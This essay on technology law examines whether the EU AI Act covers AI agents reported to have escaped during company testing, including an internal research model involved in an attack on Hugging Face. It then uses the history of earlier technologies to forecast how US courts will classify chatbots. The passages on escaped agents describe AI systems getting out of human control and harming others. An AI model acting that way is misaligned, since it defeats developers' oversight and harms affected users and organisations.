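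The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The lawyer Barry Scannell thinks the AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He told Euronews it was a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

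The comparison with viruses shows why a rule would be useful, but does not identify one in the Act. Governments regulate virus laboratories before anything escapes, whereas Article 2(8) appears to exempt AI laboratories. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an accident.

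The European Commission's statements are hard to reconcile. Its guide, *Scope and objectives*, states that research before release is "not subject to this regulation". Yet the Commission told Soares that developers' duty to control serious risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. The statements could both be right about a model that the company later sells in Europe, if releasing it creates duties about how it was developed. They are harder to reconcile for a model that never leaves the company. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack.

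Seven months before the attack, one lawyer had examined much of this problem in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). He called it an open question whether the Act covers AI that a company uses only internally, but argued that it often does, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". He would exempt systems built and used solely for scientific research, and testing done before any internal use.

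OpenAI could accept all of that and reply that it was still testing the model, presumably outside the EU. Also, the phrase Pistillo relies on applies to AI systems, whereas the Act's duties on the most serious risks apply to general-purpose models. The Act covers those models when a company places them on the market.

The Commission has a better argument in the Act's preamble, which excuses a model used for purely internal purposes only if people's rights are not affected. Euronews reported that the attack affected customers in the EU. But a preamble helps judges interpret a law and cannot create a duty by itself. Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better for a model that nobody has released. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model were already on sale in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report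 the Hugging Face attack, but that the Act may not require companies to report future incidents.

The companies may also have a defence based on timing. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The attack on Hugging Face took place three weeks before the Commission gained those powers.

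Scannell says that the Act's drafters never envisaged agents escaping during tests. They probably did not foresee the details, but the preamble mentions models that copy themselves or escape human control, so they had thought about the danger. They wrongly assumed that a model would be most dangerous after its release, as a car or a drug usually is.

As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that it could open one that month or in January, possibly over an alleged failure to assess risks during internal research. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

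## Comparisons across technologies and a forecast for AI

Scholars who have compared several technologies think lawmakers repeat a few kinds of mistake, and the AI Act's trouble with escaped agents may be an example. If the scholars are right, the record of earlier technologies should help forecast how American courts will classify AI.

### Mandel's three lessons

In 2007 Mandel drew three lessons from past disputes: old legal categories may no longer apply, decision-makers can be "blinded by the marvels of new technology", and future kinds of dispute can be unforeseeable. He repeated them in a later chapter, *Legal Evolution in Response to Technological Change*, but strengthened the third by changing "can be" to "often".

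Junk email illustrates the first lesson. Some American courts treated it as interference with someone else's computer. *Guideline I* objects that the same reasoning would make paper junk mail, unwanted telephone calls and even television advertisements unlawful. The car is a counterexample to the lesson, because judges applied the ordinary rule of reasonable care to cars from the start and still do.

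The history of fingerprint evidence supports the second lesson. In the early twentieth century, American courts let police witnesses identify murderers by their fingerprints without any data on how often such matches were wrong. The witnesses had an interest in vouching for the method because their new line of work depended on it. Some courts repeated the mistake with DNA at the end of the century, until laboratories agreed on standard procedures.

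But judges can also be too suspicious. In 1915 the US Supreme Court held that showing films was a business not protected by freedom of the press, and stressed films' capacity for evil. Chief Justice Edward White reportedly said that he had never seen a film and was not curious to see one. The Court did not reverse its position until 1952. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, a study of how judges may treat self-driving cars, starts from evidence that people are often biased against innovations. Wonder and suspicion both lead judges to assess a machine without good evidence of how it performs.

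The best example of the third lesson is the police searches of cars that Prohibition brought, which depended on an event unrelated to the car. By contrast, James Morrison in 1836 foresaw railway monopoly, and Xenophon Huddy in 1909 foresaw lawsuits against car makers. Both men predicted disputes that followed from the technology or the business itself. Forecasts about AI should therefore do better on injuries and copying, which follow from what the software does, than on disputes that depend on an outside event.

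### Graham's five themes

In 2012 the law professor Kyle Graham studied how American accident law first dealt with cars, aeroplanes, radio, television and Tasers. He found five recurring themes, and the older technologies provide evidence for and against each.

| Theme | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| The first lawsuits are unusual, but their rules last | Frightened horses filled at least 28 pages of Huddy's treatise in 1922 | Rules about stopping for a raised hand lost most of their use when horses left the roads |
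| Analogies of form wear badly | A steam tricycle as a road locomotive | A telephone as a telegraph, a ruling that judges still applied in 2002 |
| The risks are hard to separate from the benefits | Endless feeds, where the same design attracts and may harm users | Train brakes and couplers, which made railways safer and no less useful |
| Early users find it harder to win than later ones | Huddy knew of no reported case against a car maker in 1909 | Parks, an early telegraph customer, won on appeal in 1859 |
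| Doubt about the law keeps people from suing for years | New York County had only 32 tort judgments in 1870 | Authors, families and states sued AI companies within four years of ChatGPT's release |

The first theme partly reflects what lawyers keep in their books. In *Nason v. West* (1900), a New York court considered a claim over a horse frightened by a carefully driven car and wrote that "it will not do" to say that people may run any kind of contrivance on the street. A California court was still quoting this in 1952, according to an excerpt on the legal research site Alexi, but only to illustrate how courts had once struggled with cars.

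Graham's fifth theme fits AI badly. Lawyers filed many lawsuits over AI early on, so judges will have more chances to classify it in its first ten years than they had with railways.

### Twelve framings and what became of them

A rough count is possible. The table lists twelve framings of the older technologies, and "held" means that a framing passed the thirty-year test.

| Date | Framing | Result | Years to correction | Who corrected it |
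|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1821 | A railway is a toll road | Failed | 23 | Parliament, 1844 |
| 1842 | A railway is like a workshop, where workers can watch each other | Held | 66 | Congress, 1908 |
| 1859 | A telegraph company is a common carrier | Held in part | No single date | Courts in other states |
| 1880 | A telephone is a telegraph | Held | None | Nobody |
| 1881 | A light steam vehicle is a road locomotive | Failed | 15 | Parliament, 1896 |
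| 1882 | Electricity supply is a local monopoly like gas, which a town may buy after 21 years | Held in part | 6 | Parliament, 1888 |
| 1896 | Electricity is not a thing, so taking it is no crime | Held in part | 4 | The Reichstag, 1900 |
| 1907 | A car is an ordinary vehicle, not a vicious animal | Held | None | Nobody |
| 1909 | A car maker, like a carriage maker, normally owes nothing to later users | Failed | 7 | New York's highest court, 1916 |
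| 1995 | An online service that moderates is a newspaper | Failed | Under 1 | Congress, 1996 |
| 1997 | The internet is like print | Held so far | None | Nobody |
| 2000 | A server is like land | Failed | 3 | California Supreme Court, 2003 |

Four of the twelve held, three held in part and five failed. Eight have a dated correction, and those corrections took under one year, 3, 4, 6, 7, 15, 23 and 66 years. The median is six and a half years. The mean is about 16 years because the fellow-servant rule lasted 66. Legislatures made six of the eight corrections.

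Three of the failures are in the table largely because they are famous mistakes: the law requiring a man to walk in front of light vehicles, the carriage-maker rule that *MacPherson* overturned, and the Prodigy ruling. Without them, four of nine framings held (44 per cent), three held in part (33 per cent) and two failed (22 per cent). The failure rate falls by almost half, but the median delay only drops to six years.

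It would also be fair to remove the telephone ruling and *Reno v. ACLU*, which lawyers remember because they lasted. That leaves seven framings, of which two held, three held in part and two failed.

Some of the entries could also go in a different column. The steam tricycle ruling of 1881 applied a definition that Parliament was already using in 1865. Counted from that year, the framing lasted 31 years and passes the test, although it was one of the worst in the table. The fellow-servant rule also passes, although Farwell's lawyer explained what was wrong with it in 1842. The date for the toll-road framing is doubtful too, because Parliament regulated fares in 1844 but its standard terms of 1845 still let anyone run an engine on a line.

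### Why the odds are only rough

Even if these framings were a random sample of all early ones, there are only twelve, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 19 to 68 per cent.

The early classifications in this comparison are included because a historian or a later judge found them worth discussing, usually after an appeal or a debate in a legislature, so they are far from a random sample. Most early classifications caused no trouble, and a full list would probably contain many more successes.

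The twelve entries also depend on each other, so they provide less information than twelve independent ones would. The New York judges who stopped applying the carriage maker's rule to cars were working in the same tradition as the judges who had applied it, and the men who wrote the Electric Lighting Act were reacting to what Parliament had done about railways and gas.

The median delay covers only mistakes that have already been corrected, so it makes corrections in recent law look faster than they are. A bad framing from 1997 that a court overturns in 2040 would count as a success today. The two corrected internet framings each lasted less than four years, but a slow correction of a 1990s framing could not have happened yet.

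### How scholars have sorted AI

In *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by subject. Some concern what AI is (a product, a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, "autocomplete on steroids") or how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a legal person). The rest concern its uses (a weapon, "the new electricity") or its side effects (pollution). Other writers have since produced more taxonomies, including one in Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) based on conversations with several language models.

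Maas thinks each analogy for AI draws attention to certain risks and away from others, so he does not try to find the right one. He warned that treating AI as a product fails to address risks that arise during development. This was a good forecast. Three years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that the AI Act appears to exempt.

The review also contains evidence that metaphors matter less than lawyers may think. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended more policing, and people who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on public health. But most people in both groups preferred law-and-order measures, with a smaller majority in the "virus" group.

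Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, argued that three qualities make robots legally distinctive: they have bodies and can do physical harm, they do things nobody anticipated, and people respond to them as if they were alive. Cofone (2018) used nearly the same three qualities to choose analogies for AI agents.

Eleven years later, two of the three qualities Calo chose look right. The Hugging Face attack fits the second and the Garcia case fits the third, but the software in both cases had no body. Calo also described himself as conservative about the technology and expected robots mostly to solve known technical problems and get cheaper, which was much too cautious about AI.

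Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, replied in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), on the blog Balkinization, that lawyers should study how people use a technology rather than look for its essential qualities. He predicted that people would treat a robot as a person for some purposes and as an object for others, often when it suited them. Air Canada's apparent attempt to deny responsibility for its customer-service chatbot supports his prediction.

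*Technology Law* (2025), a textbook chapter, sets out Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard's three-step method, which leaves out the question of what is new about a technology. A lawyer first identifies the uncertainty: whether existing law applies, what the law ought to do, or which institution should decide. The lawyer then decides whether to wait or act early, and finally whether to stretch an old rule, write a new one or rethink the whole system of regulation.

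Crootof tried the method on cars that could drive themselves back to the lender after a missed payment. A lawyer using the usual analysis would ask whether this serves the purpose of repossession law, which is to protect public safety. Using the method, Crootof identified other interests, such as a debtor's chance to deal with a human being. A judge in an injury case would have little reason to consider those, so she recommended a statute.

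Part of the method's second step helps explain the delays in the table. Whoever loses from the first rule has to campaign to change it, and some groups are much better at this than others. Four of the eight corrected framings hurt electricity companies, makers of light vehicles and online services, and took a median of five years to correct. The other four hurt railway customers, railway workers, injured motorists and people like the Intel critic Kourosh Hamidi, and took a median of 15 years. With four cases on each side, this is only suggestive, but it fits what James Morrison and the railway workers experienced.

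### Easterbrook again

Frank Easterbrook's argument that general law is enough has returned with AI. Huddleston (2025), in *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra*, applies it to free speech, arguing that most worries about AI and speech repeat the debates of the 1990s and that existing law can resolve them. She would allow special rules only for truly new questions, or where existing law prevents people from using AI to express themselves.

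Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and offers "a defense of doing less". In his account, a new technology causes wonder, then fear, then legislation. The legislation favours established companies because they, unlike small rivals, are organised enough to shape it. Regulators also lack the detailed knowledge to write good rules, and they find existing rules hard to update. He would rely mainly on the old law of injury, contract, property and crime, with judges adapting it case by case.

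The table gives Dickinson some support. Three of the eight corrected framings came from Acts of Parliament on railways, electric light and road locomotives, and the electric light and road locomotive Acts fit his pattern of early legislation based on wrong guesses. But judges made the other five, including the fellow-servant rule, which lasted longest, and legislatures had to correct three of those five. Prodigy is the hardest case for his argument, because ordinary defamation law created the problem and a statute solved it years before New York's highest court did.

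Huddleston's narrower claim is easier to defend. Judge Conway did not need a new statute to consider whether a chatbot's words are speech, and the Supreme Court did not need one to decide *Reno v. ACLU*. But Huddleston's exception for truly new questions leaves room for disagreement about nearly every important case.

### Will courts treat chatbots as products by 2031?

A useful forecast needs a question whose answer someone can later check. One such question is whether, by the end of 2031, most American courts that have ruled on the issue will treat a chatbot as a product in claims about defective design.

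The answer is yes if courts in more than half of the published rulings say so for at least one complaint about design, such as a lack of age checks. Trial and appeal rulings count equally, and those that leave the question undecided do not count. If fewer than five courts decide it, the answer is no. If Congress settles the question, its answer replaces the count.

Judge Conway's ruling dates from May 2025, so the forecast covers a little over six and a half years of the framing's life. The right starting point is therefore the share of framings that stood without correction for that long, rather than the thirty-year results in the table. Eight of the twelve did, which is 67 per cent, or odds of 2 to 1. The four that did not were the Prodigy ruling, the treatment of a server as land, the German ruling on electricity and the first Electric Lighting Act. Excluding the three famous failures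 leaves six of nine, also 67 per cent.

These odds still need adjusting for what is particular to chatbots. Each adjustment multiplies the odds by a factor chosen by judgment.

| Reason | Multiply odds by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: eight of twelve | | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| A framing can survive in one state without spreading | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The question needs only one kind of design complaint to succeed | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
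| Other lawmakers are moving the same way | 1.5 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The companies that would lose are well organised | 0.75 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |

The first adjustment is large because the starting figure measures whether rulings lasted, while the forecast is about whether most courts will adopt them. California's ruling that telegraph companies were common carriers lasted, but hardly any other court adopted it. Only Florida's courts treat the car as a dangerous instrumentality, and they have done so for more than a century.

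Plaintiffs can improve their chances by choosing complaints that resemble ordinary defects. A missing age check is easier to compare to a missing safety guard than an idea the chatbot expressed would be. Conway's distinction lets a court accept the first kind of claim and reject the second, which would still count as a yes.

The third adjustment, for the EU's new Product Liability Directive and the bill by Senators Durbin and Hawley, is modest because neither binds an American judge today. The last adjustment reflects how Congress protected an industry within a year of the Prodigy ruling. AI companies have at least as much reason to ask Congress for protection, and they could also persuade judges that the claims against them are really about speech.

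The result is about 70 per cent, but anything from 50 to 85 would be defensible. A multiplier of 1.25 instead of 2 for the design complaints would lower the result to 58 per cent.

A ruling by the highest court of California or New York that a chatbot is a product would move the estimate to about 85 per cent, and a ruling the other way would move it to about 50. If Congress passed the Durbin and Hawley bill, the forecast outcome would be almost certain. If Congress instead barred such claims under state law, the chance would fall below 20 per cent. Settlements like Garcia's could also affect the estimate, because they could leave fewer than five rulings to count.

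The forecast depends as much on how the question is worded as on the evidence. For example, the chance that most of the fifty state supreme courts will call chatbots products by 2031 is under 5 per cent, because most of them will not have had a case on the issue by then.

### Speed

AI may change too quickly for any of this history to apply. A chatbot in 2025 mainly answered messages. By 2031 many lawsuits may concern agents that spend money or write software, and courts could settle the product question for a kind of program few people still use.

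In *Zippo* (1997), which Calo describes, a federal court held that a company could be sued in Pennsylvania on the basis of its website if the site was "interactive", but not if it was "passive" and only presented information. Some courts followed this test and others did not. Almost every commercial website is now interactive, so the test no longer does much to distinguish one from another.

The *Zippo* test depended on a feature of the websites of 1997. Judges who ask about the reason for a rule are less likely to produce tests that go out of date when the technology changes. A duty to take reasonable care worked for cars at ten miles an hour and at seventy, because what counts as reasonable can change with the machine. Rapid change in AI is therefore a reason to expect that definitions based on how today's chatbots work will soon be outdated, but a weaker reason to doubt that broad duties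 will last.

### Systems that act on their own

Apart from breakdowns, railways and telephones did only what people made them do. Some software acts unpredictably by design, and Calo explains why this causes trouble for accident law. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window and hits someone, a court can presume that the owner was careless, because careful businesses do not let barrels fall and only the owner controlled them. But if several robots help to diagnose and treat an unconscious patient, control may be divided among the hospital, the manufacturers and the programmers, and perhaps none of them has enough control for the presumption to apply.

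The law has experience with things that act on their own. Calo cites a 1981 article that compared intelligent machines with dangerous animals, slaves, children and agents, among others. For driverless cars, scholars have suggested comparisons with elevators, autopilots and human beings, while *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* argues that the horse is a better comparison. Owners and employers have long had to pay for some of the harm their animals and employees cause, even when the owner or employer was not at fault.

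The law on dangerous animals is an imperfect guide to AI because, under the traditional rule, the owner of a dog that has bitten someone learns only that this dog is dangerous. Thousands of customers may be using copies of the same AI model, so one serious incident is a warning about all of them. Courts could therefore hold a developer responsible sooner than a dog owner. Developers would then have a reason to argue that each incident depended on what a particular customer did.

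This difference weakens the forecast for agents more than the forecast for chatbots, because leaving out a chatbot's age check is the company's choice, whatever the software does afterwards.

### A technology with many uses

AI may never get a single legal label. The same model can summarise a contract, keep a lonely person company and look for weaknesses in a bank's software, and different laws apply to each use. Maas's 55 analogies for AI could be a sign that the question "what is AI in law?" has no answer.

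Electricity was a general-purpose technology too. It lit houses, drove trams and carried messages, and no court or legislature settled on a single definition of it for all legal purposes. British law treated its supply like the supply of gas, and countries disagreed about whether electricity was a thing that could be stolen. Courts and legislatures managed by answering one question at a time, and each answer could last or fail without affecting the others.

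The comparison with electricity is limited because AI models differ in their knowledge, restrictions and error rates, whereas current is much the same whatever its source. AI output can also be defamatory or include medical advice, so AI will raise questions that electricity never did. Courts may also answer the same question differently for different companies' models, as the English and German rulings on whether models contain copies already suggest. The history of electricity is still a good reason to expect many partial labels for AI, and to ask forecasters which rule they have in mind.
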